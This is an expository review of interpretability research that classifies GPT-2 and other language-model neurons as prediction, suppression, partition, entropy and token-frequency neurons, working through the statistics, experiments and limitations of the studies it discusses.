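*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) clusters 2,048 SAE features into ten groups by comparing graphs of tokens, and finds families such as punctuation and code. It illustrates these families with the tokens that activate each feature most, so they describe what the features respond to. A feature that responds to an opening bracket may well promote a different token.

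Studies that sort components by their token effects mostly use rules. Gurnee and colleagues apply rules based on skew and kurtosis to GPT-2's neurons, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies a pass-or-fail criterion to the output tokens of SAE features. Rules don't require a preset number of clusters (K) or a random seed, and a component's class doesn't change when the researcher adds other components to the sample. But a rule finds only the kinds of component its designer thought of, and its threshold can determine how common each kind appears to be.

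## Prediction, suppression and partition neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues use a set of rules to sort GPT-2 neurons into three output types. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. A partition neuron raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of the rest. They determine a neuron's type from its static token effects, so the type depends only on the model's weights.

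Much of the same study concerns universality, meaning whether models trained from different random weights develop neurons that are active on the same inputs. Universality is a property of a neuron's activations and is not necessarily connected to its output type. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the paper's title mentions only universality.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

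The main experiment used five GPT2-medium models with the same training data but different random seeds. Each has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total. For each neuron in one model, Gurnee and colleagues computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four models, over 100 million tokens of text. They kept the neuron's highest correlation with each of the other models.

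With 98,304 candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well with almost anything, so the raw figure means little without a baseline. Their baseline replaces the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures carry much the same information but no longer correspond to individual units. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between its best match among real neurons and its best match among mixtures, averaged over the four other models:

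ϱ_i = (1/4) Σ_m (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

Here ρ_ij is the correlation with real neuron j of model m, and ρ̄_ij is the correlation with mixture j. If a neuron's highest correlations average 0.8 with real neurons and 0.25 with mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, exceeded 0.5. The paper acknowledges that there is no principled reason to choose 0.5 as the threshold. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT2-small. One explanation the paper offers is that larger models have fewer universal neurons. That fits the two GPT-2 models, but Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small, so size alone cannot explain the differences.

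Neurons tended to have counterparts in all the models or in none. Among universal neurons, the gap between the best-matching and worst-matching of the other four models averaged only 0.105. Their counterparts also tended to lie at similar depths.

Most of the families found among universal neurons are named for the inputs that activate them, so their names don't indicate which tokens they promote. Unigram neurons are active on one particular word or word fragment and occur mainly in the first two layers. Alphabet neurons are active on a single letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron of this kind. Other families respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features or topics such as places in Canada.

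### Testing a label against a neuron

To assign these names, Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many neurons by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test is a yes-or-no property, such as "all capitals" or "contains a digit". Grammatical properties came from spaCy, a language-processing package. For a neuron with activations v over many positions, and a property y that is 1 where it holds and 0 elsewhere, the score is the share of the variance in v that the property removes:

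score = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

β is the fraction of positions where the property holds, and σ² is the variance. If knowing y fixes the activation exactly, both groups have zero variance and the score is 1. If y is irrelevant, the groups vary as much as the whole, and the score is about 0.

The researchers then applied their tests to W_U w_out, the neuron's static token effects. Here the data points are vocabulary tokens instead of positions in a text. Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and a neuron has an effect of +3 on one and −1/3 on each of the other nine. The variance is 1. A label that covers only the promoted token scores 1. A label that covers this token and one other scores 0.44, because the two have very different effects. A label that covers only one of the unpromoted tokens scores about 0.01.

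The score is highest for labels that are neither too broad nor too narrow, but scores for large and small sets of tokens aren't comparable. Suppose a neuron's effects on GPT-2's 50,257 tokens are normally distributed noise, except that 300 related tokens sit 6.6 standard deviations higher. The pattern is extremely clear, but the correct label scores only about 0.21 because the 300 tokens are a small part of the vocabulary. A neuron that separates two halves of the vocabulary by two standard deviations scores 0.5. A modest score for "years" can therefore be better evidence than a higher one for "begins with a space".

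### Skew and kurtosis

Tests of this kind work only for properties that someone has thought of in advance. The shape of the distribution of token effects requires no such list. Skew measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its variation comes from a few extreme values. For V tokens with effects e_i, mean μ and standard deviation s, they are

skew = (1/V) Σ_i ((e_i − μ)/s)³

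kurtosis = (1/V) Σ_i ((e_i − μ)/s)⁴

Cubing preserves the sign of each deviation, so skew is positive when the extreme values lie above the mean and negative when they lie below it. The fourth power removes the sign and magnifies large deviations far more than small ones.

The effects in the ten-token example have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their skew is the mean of their cubes and their kurtosis is the mean of their fourth powers. The skew is (27 − 9 × 1/27)/10 = 2.67. The kurtosis is (81 + 9 × 1/81)/10 = 8.11, and nearly all of it comes from the single promoted token.

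| Effects on ten tokens | Skew | Kurtosis | Neuron type it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of +3, nine of −1/3 | 2.67 | 8.11 | Prediction |
| One of −3, nine of +1/3 | −2.67 | 8.11 | Suppression |
| Five of +1, five of −1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |

Reversing all the signs turns the prediction pattern into the suppression pattern and changes only the sign of the skew. The even split has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, while a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, subtract 3 so that the normal distribution scores zero, but Gurnee and colleagues do not. With the subtraction, the kurtosis values in the table would be 5.11 and −2.

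These statistics ignore the overall size of the effects. Doubling every effect changes neither skew nor kurtosis, so a neuron can have a sharply peaked distribution and still contribute almost nothing to the logits. To detect partition neurons, Gurnee and colleagues therefore look at variance as well, since these neurons move most of the vocabulary by a substantial amount. (Neurons with an unusually low variance include the entropy neurons, which change the confidence of a prediction without favouring particular tokens.)

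For their statistics by layer, they replaced the dot product between w_out and each token's unembedding row with the cosine similarity, which stops tokens with unusually long rows from dominating the tails. Avrahamy and colleagues encountered this problem when their search for high-kurtosis directions kept returning "glitch tokens", rarely trained tokens whose vectors have extreme lengths. They had to exclude these tokens from the calculation.

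In one analysis, Gurnee and colleagues select neurons with a kurtosis above 10. This threshold is strict. The invented neuron with 300 promoted tokens reaches it only when the set stands 6.6 standard deviations above the noise. At three standard deviations, the label would still be easy to read off a sorted list, but the kurtosis is 3.4, close to that of pure noise. A neuron that promotes only one token would need to raise it by about 24.5 standard deviations to reach the threshold. A count based on this threshold therefore includes only very clean cases, and it favours sets of some size over single tokens.

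### Years, parentheses and leading spaces

The paper illustrates each type with a neuron from one of the GPT2-medium models. The prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years. Its effects on other tokens cluster near zero, so its kurtosis is high. The suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and it has high kurtosis and negative skew. The partition neuron promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the rest.

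A leading space in GPT-2's vocabulary usually marks the start of a new word, so the partition neuron plausibly helps determine whether the current word is finished. Naming this neuron after its top 30 tokens would be misleading. They would all begin with a space, but they might otherwise look unrelated or share an accidental theme.

Prediction and partition neurons differ in degree. If a neuron raises a fraction p of the vocabulary by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, centring makes the unchanged tokens appear slightly suppressed. The kurtosis is then 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which falls steadily from 8.11 at p = 0.1 to 1 at p = 0.5, with no natural boundary at which a large promoted set becomes one side of a partition.

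Different neurons often affect the same tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found clusters of these, which include both prediction and suppression neurons. For instance, GPT2-medium has one neuron that promotes years and another that suppresses the same range of numbers.

In later layers, almost all universal neurons belong to one of the three types, but a neuron that clearly belongs to one of these types does not necessarily have a counterpart in another model.

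High kurtosis seems to identify neurons with a single theme. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier work had identified as encoding one concept each and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis was near the value for a normal distribution before training and rose sharply early in training, so the peaked distributions are learned and do not come from the unembedding matrix alone.

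Low kurtosis is harder to interpret. Avrahamy and colleagues argue that many ordinary neurons promote several sets of tokens at once, which lowers their kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions with high kurtosis, masks the tokens responsible for each one it finds, and searches again. Finding such directions is weak evidence because the search selects for kurtosis, so they also tested the effect of removing them. They prompted the model to describe a neuron's output vector in words, then repeated this with one direction removed from the vector. That direction's tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different direction made them appear 14% to 24% more often on average. This test measures what a model can decode from the vector, not what the neuron does while the model processes ordinary text. Still, it suggests that neurons with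 low kurtosis often have several token labels rather than none.

### Prediction in the later layers, suppression at the end

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in all five GPT2-medium models. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about halfway through the network. In the last few layers the balance shifts abruptly, and suppression neurons become much more numerous. The pattern hardly varied between the five seeds.

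Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of GPT-2's shared embedding matrix. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output logits, so a neuron that writes information about an input token can look as if it were predicting that token. The Pythia models use separate matrices for the two steps.

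The scarcity of prediction neurons in early layers is less informative than their abundance in later ones, because W_U w_out leaves out an early neuron's effects through later layers. The pattern does establish that late neurons write to the residual stream in directions that closely match small sets of output tokens, and that the sign of this effect changes near the end of the network.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) finds that prediction and suppression neurons also tend to lie in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a newer model whose neurons have an extra gate. Looped models run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the looped models have these neurons in the final section, which runs only once. One model, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block.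 Its later passes therefore start from a vector that already favours particular output tokens, and its first layers have to convert that vector back. A neuron's static label is the same on every pass because its weights don't change, but its role in the computation may change.

### Four stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, built the depth pattern into a broader account of what happens at different depths. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, except when the change affected the first layer or, in Pythia, the last. From this and other measurements they proposed four stages:

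1. Detokenization: early attention heads gather nearby tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the model builds up features of the context but makes little progress towards a specific next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many components turn those features into candidate tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features and candidates that the model no longer needs.

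Prediction neurons mark the third stage and suppression neurons the fourth. Across 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi models, prediction neurons were densest about 85% of the way through the model, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers. In the Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

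Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how far each layer's provisional prediction was from the final one. The distance began to fall quickly at about the depth where prediction neurons appeared. Phi-1, which has fewer prediction neurons than related models, also approached its final prediction more gradually. These are only correlations, and other things also change between the middle and the end of a network, including the size of the MLP outputs. Deleting a whole layer removes its attention heads and all its other neurons too, so the layer-deletion experiments do not isolate the contribution of prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis and caution that the boundaries are fuzzy and that averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

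"Sharpening" may also be an inaccurate name for the last stage. A suppression neuron makes the prediction more concentrated if it lowers tokens that compete with the leading candidate, but less concentrated if it lowers the leading candidate itself. The same neuron, with the same token label, can have either effect, depending on which tokens other components have already promoted. In some Pythia models, the provisional prediction became less concentrated in the final layers, which Lad and colleagues interpret as a correction of overconfidence.

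### Why a year-suppressing neuron is active before years

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. One would expect the opposite, for example that a neuron that suppresses years would be active where a year would be out of place. These neurons seem harmful if judged only by their effect on the probability of the correct token.

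A suppression neuron can only matter where its tokens already have a substantial probability, since lowering the logit of a token with negligible probability changes almost nothing. These are mostly contexts where those tokens often occur.

Suppression can help when the other components make some tokens too likely. Suppose in a certain kind of context they give years a probability of 90%, but a year actually follows only 75% of the time. A suppression neuron that lowers the logits of years by 1.1 brings the probability down to 75%.

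| Next token | How often | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 75% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Something else | 25% | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome, with all years counted as one outcome. The neuron makes the prediction worse in three quarters of the cases where it is active, but the average loss still falls. Training minimises the average loss, so it would favour such a neuron. A year would usually come next when the neuron was active, which matches what the researchers saw.

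Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression neurons are active when a token from their set is plausible but not certain. They propose an ensemble hypothesis based on this interpretation and the observation that many prediction and suppression neurons share a target. Under this hypothesis, each neuron makes its own imperfect estimate of whether, say, a year comes next, and the model adds up these estimates to get a more reliable and better calibrated one.

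The benefit of an ensemble depends on how independent its members' errors are. If n estimates each have an error variance of s², and any two errors have a correlation of r, their average has an error variance of

s² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

With ten neurons and independent errors, the variance falls to a tenth of the original, but with a correlation of 0.5 between errors it falls only to 55%, and adding more neurons could not bring it below half. Neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream, which is a good reason to expect their errors to be correlated. Gurnee and colleagues did not measure this correlation, so the hypothesis remains a reasonable guess.

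The study lists other explanations for near-duplicate neurons. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, may lead the model to spread a task over several neurons. Some duplicates may be left over from an earlier phase of training. Others may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. The researchers found very few neurons with nearly identical weights. They take this as support for either ensembling or the last explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

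Lad and colleagues tested the idea more directly with the suffix "-ing". They took 32 highly active prediction and suppression neurons, including some from GPT-2 XL, and trained linear classifiers on their activations to predict whether the next token would be "ing". The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and performed about as well as the model. Every classifier that combined several neurons did better than any single-neuron classifier, and some outperformed the model.

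The explanation above fits very well with the finding that suppression neurons were the best single predictors. The evidence for ensembling is weaker, because a classifier with more informative inputs will usually do better whether or not the model combines those inputs the same way. The classifier outperformed the model, but on an easier task, since it answered a yes-or-no question on balanced data while the model had to pick one token from its whole vocabulary. A stronger test would remove the year neurons one at a time and then in groups, and check whether the model's predicted probabilities for years drift away from how often years occur.

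Late suppression doesn't always help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies character-counting tasks and uses the logit lens to trace at what point a model suppresses the correct answer. Such cases don't refute the calibration account, because a mechanism that improves the average over all text can still hurt performance on one unusual task. But they mean that the label "suppression neuron" isn't evidence that the suppression is a useful correction.

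### A neuron for " an"

In contrast to the family of year neurons, a single neuron in GPT-2 large, neuron 892 in layer 31, plays a major part in predicting one token, " an" (the space is part of the token). English requires "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that writes one token at a time must predict the word after the article to choose between " a" and " an".

The experiment on neuron 892 used a prompt about picking an apple, for which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made " a" the top prediction. The experiment then reran the lemon prompt with single activations restored from the apple prompt, a technique called activation patching, and measured how much of the difference between the logits of " an" and " a" came back. Restoring the whole layer-31 MLP recovered 49% of the difference, and restoring neuron 892 alone recovered 50%. The other 5,119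 neurons in the layer therefore made no net contribution on this prompt.

The neuron's weights are consistent with this. Its output vector has a much higher dot product with the unembedding row of " an" than with those of unrelated words, and the other tokens that stand out are the variants "an", " An" and "An". In a sample of about 10 million tokens, the model's top prediction was " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always at high activations. The relationship was somewhat noisy, and several other neurons also promote " an", though less strongly.

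A search for more neurons of this kind showed that a single target token is often too narrow a label. The neuron in layer 28 that best matched " though" also promoted " however", so counting only predictions of " though" made its activations look erratic. The cleanest results came from pairs in which the neuron and the token were each other's best match, such as a neuron in layer 33 and the token "i".

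The label " an" correctly describes what neuron 892 writes, but it doesn't explain how the model predicts that a vowel is coming, which requires looking at the neuron's inputs. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) calls such units next-token neurons and looks for the attention heads that activate them. If a head's output has a high dot product with the input weights of a later next-token neuron, the head is helping to predict that neuron's token. The researchers can then compare prompts where the head activates the neuron strongly with prompts where it doesn't, and ask GPT-4 to describe the difference. The neuron's token label therefore helps researchers study heads, whose own outputs are harder to read.

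### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training and tested the effect of removing universal neurons. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they define universality by activations, so their results concern neurons that are active on the same inputs in different models, whatever their output type.

At 100,000 training steps, a quarter of the way through, 4.74% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5 with a neuron in another model. The share was 5.56% at 200,000 steps and 5.71% at 300,000. It also rose gradually under stricter and looser thresholds. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% did. Most of the universal neurons had already formed by the earliest checkpoint, so the study doesn't show when in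 the first quarter of training they formed.

Nandan and colleagues ablated neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially and raised its loss, while they report that removing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean that a model can lose about 94% of its neurons and hardly change. That is difficult to believe, because removing a single early layer badly impaired the models tested by Lad and colleagues. The methods section mentions "control" neurons, and the result would be far less surprising if these were a smaller sample of the non-universal neurons.

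Removing universal neurons had by far the largest effect in the first layer. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the universal neurons there are mostly unigram and position neurons, which supply later layers with information about the input. Prediction and suppression neurons are found toward the end of the network. The ablation therefore supports the view that universal neurons matter to the model, but it provides very little evidence about whether neurons with a clear token label matter.

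## Neurons that change confidence while favouring no particular tokens

Neuron 945 in layer 23 of a GPT2-medium model has no useful token list. Its output vector is among the longest in the model, but its static token effects have a lower variance than those of any other neuron. It hardly changes any logit relative to the other logits, so it is not a prediction, suppression or partition neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues noticed neuron 945 while looking through the neurons with the largest weights, where it ranked 15th. Because of weight decay, a model should keep large weights only if they reduce the loss. Most of the other large-weight neurons were active on the token that marks the beginning of a text. Neuron 945 was more puzzling because it is in layer 23, the last layer. It can therefore affect the prediction only through the final normalisation and the unembedding, and it has almost no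 direct effect through the unembedding.

### Changing every logit through the normalisation scale

A model with two tokens shows how such a neuron can matter. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for "yes" and (−1, 0) for "no", so the second coordinate of the residual stream has no direct effect on the logits. If the residual vector is (3, 3), the final RMSNorm divides it by 3, and the logits are 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". This gap of 2 gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88.

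Now a neuron adds 4.94 to the second coordinate. The vector becomes (3, 7.94), and its scale doubles to 6. The logits shrink to 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.73. "Yes" is still the more likely token, because dividing all logits by the same positive number cannot change their order, whatever the vocabulary size. This has the same effect as doubling the temperature, which people raise to make a model's output more varied.

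The neuron's static readout is 0 for both tokens. Its direct logit attribution is also 0, because that method holds the scale at its recorded value. Its exact direct effect is −0.5 for "yes" and +0.5 for "no".

The same neuron can also make the model more confident. If the residual vector is (3, −3) and the neuron adds 2 to the second coordinate, the scale falls from 3 to about 2.24 and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.88 to 0.94. Confidence rises here because the neuron's output shortens the residual vector; an output that lengthened it would lower confidence.

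Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by fixing neuron 945's activation at a series of values. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding those with unusually large weights or unusually low logit variance. As neuron 945's activation increased, the normalisation scale rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token mostly stayed the same. The entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, also rose. The loss increased if the model had been underconfident and decreased if it had been overconfident. They named this kind of unit an entropy neuron.

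Neuron 2882 in layer 22 writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886). Fixing its activation at higher values lowered the scale and the entropy. A GPT2-small model had a more dramatic pair of this kind.

An activation set by hand may never occur in ordinary text, so these experiments do not show that the model uses the neurons to regulate its confidence. Gurnee and colleagues make this point, and they also saw cases where a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the entropy. One possible reason, based on the two-token model, is that the rest of the language model has already written a large negative value along the neuron's direction, so a positive activation shortens the vector.

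### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined these neurons at their natural activations. They began with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which gives perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each direction has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix amplifies it. In GPT-2 small, the singular values of the 768 directions drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th.

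Stolfo and colleagues call the space spanned by the last few directions an effective null space because it has very little influence on the logits, while a true null space would have none. This is surprising because the model has far fewer dimensions than tokens, yet leaves about a dozen dimensions almost unused.

One cause may be dropout, a training method that randomly sets some values to zero, which encourages a network to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among roughly the ten smallest. A single pair of models is limited evidence, and it does not rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

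To find entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer for long output vectors with a low value of

LogitVar(w_out) = Var_t [ u_t · w_out / (‖u_t‖ ‖w_out‖) ]

where u_t is the unembedding row of token t and the variance runs over the vocabulary. The quantity in brackets is the cosine between the neuron's output vector and the token's row. In GPT-2 small they picked out six neurons with large weights and low LogitVar, and all six write almost exclusively to the effective null space. A neuron's projection onto that space can therefore serve as a second criterion:

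ρ = ‖V_0^T w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

V_0 contains the ignored directions, and ρ ranges from 0 for a neuron that writes nothing to them to 1 for a neuron that writes only to them. Stolfo and colleagues used the last 12 directions for GPT-2 small and the last 40, about 1% of the total, for LLaMA2 7B.

### Measuring how much of the effect passes through the scale

The weights show that these neurons could work by changing the scale. To find out whether they do, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss in two ways. In one run the final normalisation recomputed its scale as usual, which gives the total effect. In the other they kept the scale at its original value. They call the second result the direct effect, but Baroni and colleagues use that term for a quantity that includes the change in scale, so "frozen-scale effect" is less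 confusing. The share of the neuron's effect that passes through the normalisation is then

share = 1 − (frozen-scale effect / total effect)

If replacing the activation changes the loss by 0.020 on average, and by 0.004 with the scale frozen, the share of the effect that acts through the scale is 80%. This share can be negative if the effect through the scale and the remaining effect partly cancel.

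On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small. Freezing it removed a substantial part of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and most of the effect for some of them.

The same analysis covered GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models (410 million and 1 billion parameters), Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. All had neurons that write mainly to the ignored directions. In GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of these neurons' effect passed through the normalisation. In the Pythia and Gemma models the share was only 30% to 40%, so changes of scale explain less than half of the neurons' effect there.

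### Entropy neurons in ordinary and repeated text

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small is one of the strongest entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues tested its effect by capping its activation at its average. This slightly reduced the loss on tokens the model was already predicting well, and greatly increased it on some tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one text about skin treatments, the model predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the writer had misspelled the word as "Mesotheraphy", which splits into different tokens. The neuron was active there and limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaved similarly.

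Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. Neurons that suppress year tokens may do something similar, but an entropy neuron lowers the probability of the most likely token, whatever that token is.

Repeating text is a controlled way to make the model very confident. The researchers took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them once. On the second copy, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The model's loss and entropy both fall. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially on the second copy.

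Holding neuron 2378 at its first-copy average during the second copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron was making the model much less certain. Neurons 584 and 2123 had a small effect in the opposite direction. All three meet the weight-based definition of an entropy neuron, which identifies a mechanism but doesn't specify whether the neuron raises or lowers confidence.

In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the effect of neuron 2378 was smaller, at most a 20% reduction in entropy. Neuron 2870 was strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition. After "Mr. Smith", for example, a second "Mr." may introduce someone else, so lower confidence makes sense until more of the phrase has recurred.

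To test whether induction heads drive these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues forced a head to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches it off. Doing this to one head in layer 5 lowered the average activation of neuron 2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two more induction heads as well brought the activation close to its level on the first copy, while switching off other heads from the same layers had little effect.

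They then replaced the layer-5 head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes information about the particular token but keeps whatever is common to all repetitions. The activation fell only to about 8, which suggests that the neuron responds mainly to a general signal that text is repeating. The signal probably reaches most of the entropy neurons through other components, because the induction heads' outputs often directly oppose the change in activation. Adding the average output during the first copy did not activate the neurons either, so the explanation is missing some further condition. *INTRYGUE* (2026) points out that exact repetitions and short repeated phrases are a narrow test. It remains open whether the same mechanism operates when a model has to reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in training.

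### Neurons that follow token frequency

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered a type of neuron that changes confidence through the logits themselves. A token-frequency neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training data. If f_i is that frequency and the neuron adds k · log f_i to each logit, the new probabilities are

p_i′ ∝ p_i · f_i^k

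With k = 0.5, if one token is 100 times as common as another, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of 10. The rule applies to every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

Such a neuron is useful because token frequencies are a reasonable prediction when the context is uninformative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, whose training data is public, predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies (the correlation between entropy and distance from those frequencies was −0.63). By contrast, an entropy neuron that increases the scale moves the prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens.

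To identify token-frequency neurons, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and then restored the part of the logit change that lay along the log-frequency pattern. If v is the centred vector of log frequencies, l the original logits and l′ the logits after the replacement, the corrected logits are

l″ = l′ + [(l − l′) · v / ‖v‖²] v

If this correction substantially shrinks a neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron must have been working largely through token frequency. This was true of several neurons in the last layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. For the strongest such neurons in GPT-2 small and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, about 60% of the effect came through the frequency pattern. The GPT-2 result is less certain because OpenAI did not release the training data, so the researchers had to estimate frequencies from a similar collection of web text.

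A list of top tokens is misleading for these neurons. If a neuron promotes frequent tokens, its list begins with tokens like the comma, the full stop and "the", and a reader would probably label it a neuron for punctuation and grammatical words. But it also raises "dog" relative to "dachshund", and neither appears near the top of the list. If a neuron promotes rare tokens instead, its list contains the rarest fragments in the vocabulary and looks like noise. Comparing the neuron's effects on all tokens with the tokens' log frequencies reveals the dependence on frequency.

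A neuron that suppresses common tokens can move the prediction either towards or away from the token frequencies. Neuron 417 in the last layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet a higher activation moves the prediction towards the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. For example, if a common token makes up 80% of a text with only two distinct tokens and the model gives it a probability of 90%, suppressing it can bring the prediction closer to 80%.

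Liu, Arora and colleagues propose a more general account in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026). They used linear regression on the unembedding rows to look for one direction d in the residual stream whose logits reproduce the token frequencies, and found a good match in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. The final vector splits into λd plus a perpendicular remainder, and λ acts as an exponent on the token frequencies, like k above. On Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as context accumulated. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through.

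Liu and colleagues conclude that token-frequency neurons are surface manifestations of this direction, and that any component changes the model's reliance on frequency exactly to the extent that it writes along d. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. The unembedding amplifies some directions more than others, so two perpendicular residual vectors can have correlated token effects. A neuron that writes perpendicular to d can therefore still favour common tokens. For labelling, comparing a component's token effects with log frequency is safer than measuring how much it writes along d.

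### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the entropy-neuron account is right, these neurons should stop working in a model whose normalisation scale cannot vary. Baroni and colleagues produced such models by fixing σ in each LayerNorm at its average value, which makes the operation linear. Fixing every σ at once ruins a model, so they fixed them one at a time while continuing to train the model on web text, starting with the LayerNorms before the MLPs and ending with the final one. They also added a loss term to make the standard deviations of residual vectors similar across positions.

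The method worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On a filtered set of varied texts, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. The comparison models included controls that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm.

These models also give a point of comparison for the error of direct logit attribution (DLA) on attention heads. Baroni and colleagues measured it against the exact direct effect (DE) on the correct token's logit, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens:

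error = mean |DLA − DE| / mean |DE|

In the original GPT-2 small, the error was 49.07%, with a 95% interval from 29.92% to 66.10%. In the control model it was 57.85%, so extra training alone does not reduce it. In the model without LayerNorm it was necessarily 0%, because the two quantities have the same formula once the scale is constant.

Baroni and colleagues identified the same top three entropy neurons, which they call confidence neurons, in the original GPT-2 medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. In the original, replacing the activations of all three with their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control and not measurable in the model without LayerNorm. This is strong evidence that the neurons depend on a variable scale.

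Labelling neurons by their weights alone can be misleading. In the model without LayerNorm, the three neurons still had long output vectors and low LogitVar, and in both model sizes examined, the top entropy neuron still wrote mainly to the ignored directions. A search by weights would therefore label them entropy neurons, even though they no longer affect entropy in that model.

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 medium was overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons probably contributes but is unlikely to be the whole cause, because disabling the top three lowers entropy by just over 3%, compared with the observed drop of about 12%. In GPT-2 small, disabling the top three in the control model did lower its entropy to that of the model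 without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

GPT-2 XL fits the pattern less well. Baroni and colleagues report that disabling its first three entropy neurons changed confidence in the opposite direction from the change in smaller models, although their descriptions of the two directions are inconsistent.

### Consequences for rankings and groups

An error of 49% does not mean that half of all token labels are wrong. Its consequences depend on how the error varies between tokens and between components, which follows from the formulas. Let σ be the scale with a component present, σ′ the scale without it, and k = σ/σ′. If L is the model's own logit for a token, leaving out fixed bias terms, then

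DE = k · DLA + (1 − k) · L

DLA − DE = (k − 1) · (L − DLA)

For an entropy neuron, DLA is close to zero and nearly the whole effect is (1 − k) · L. In the two-token example, k is 2 and L is 0.5 for "yes", which gives the correct effect of −0.5.

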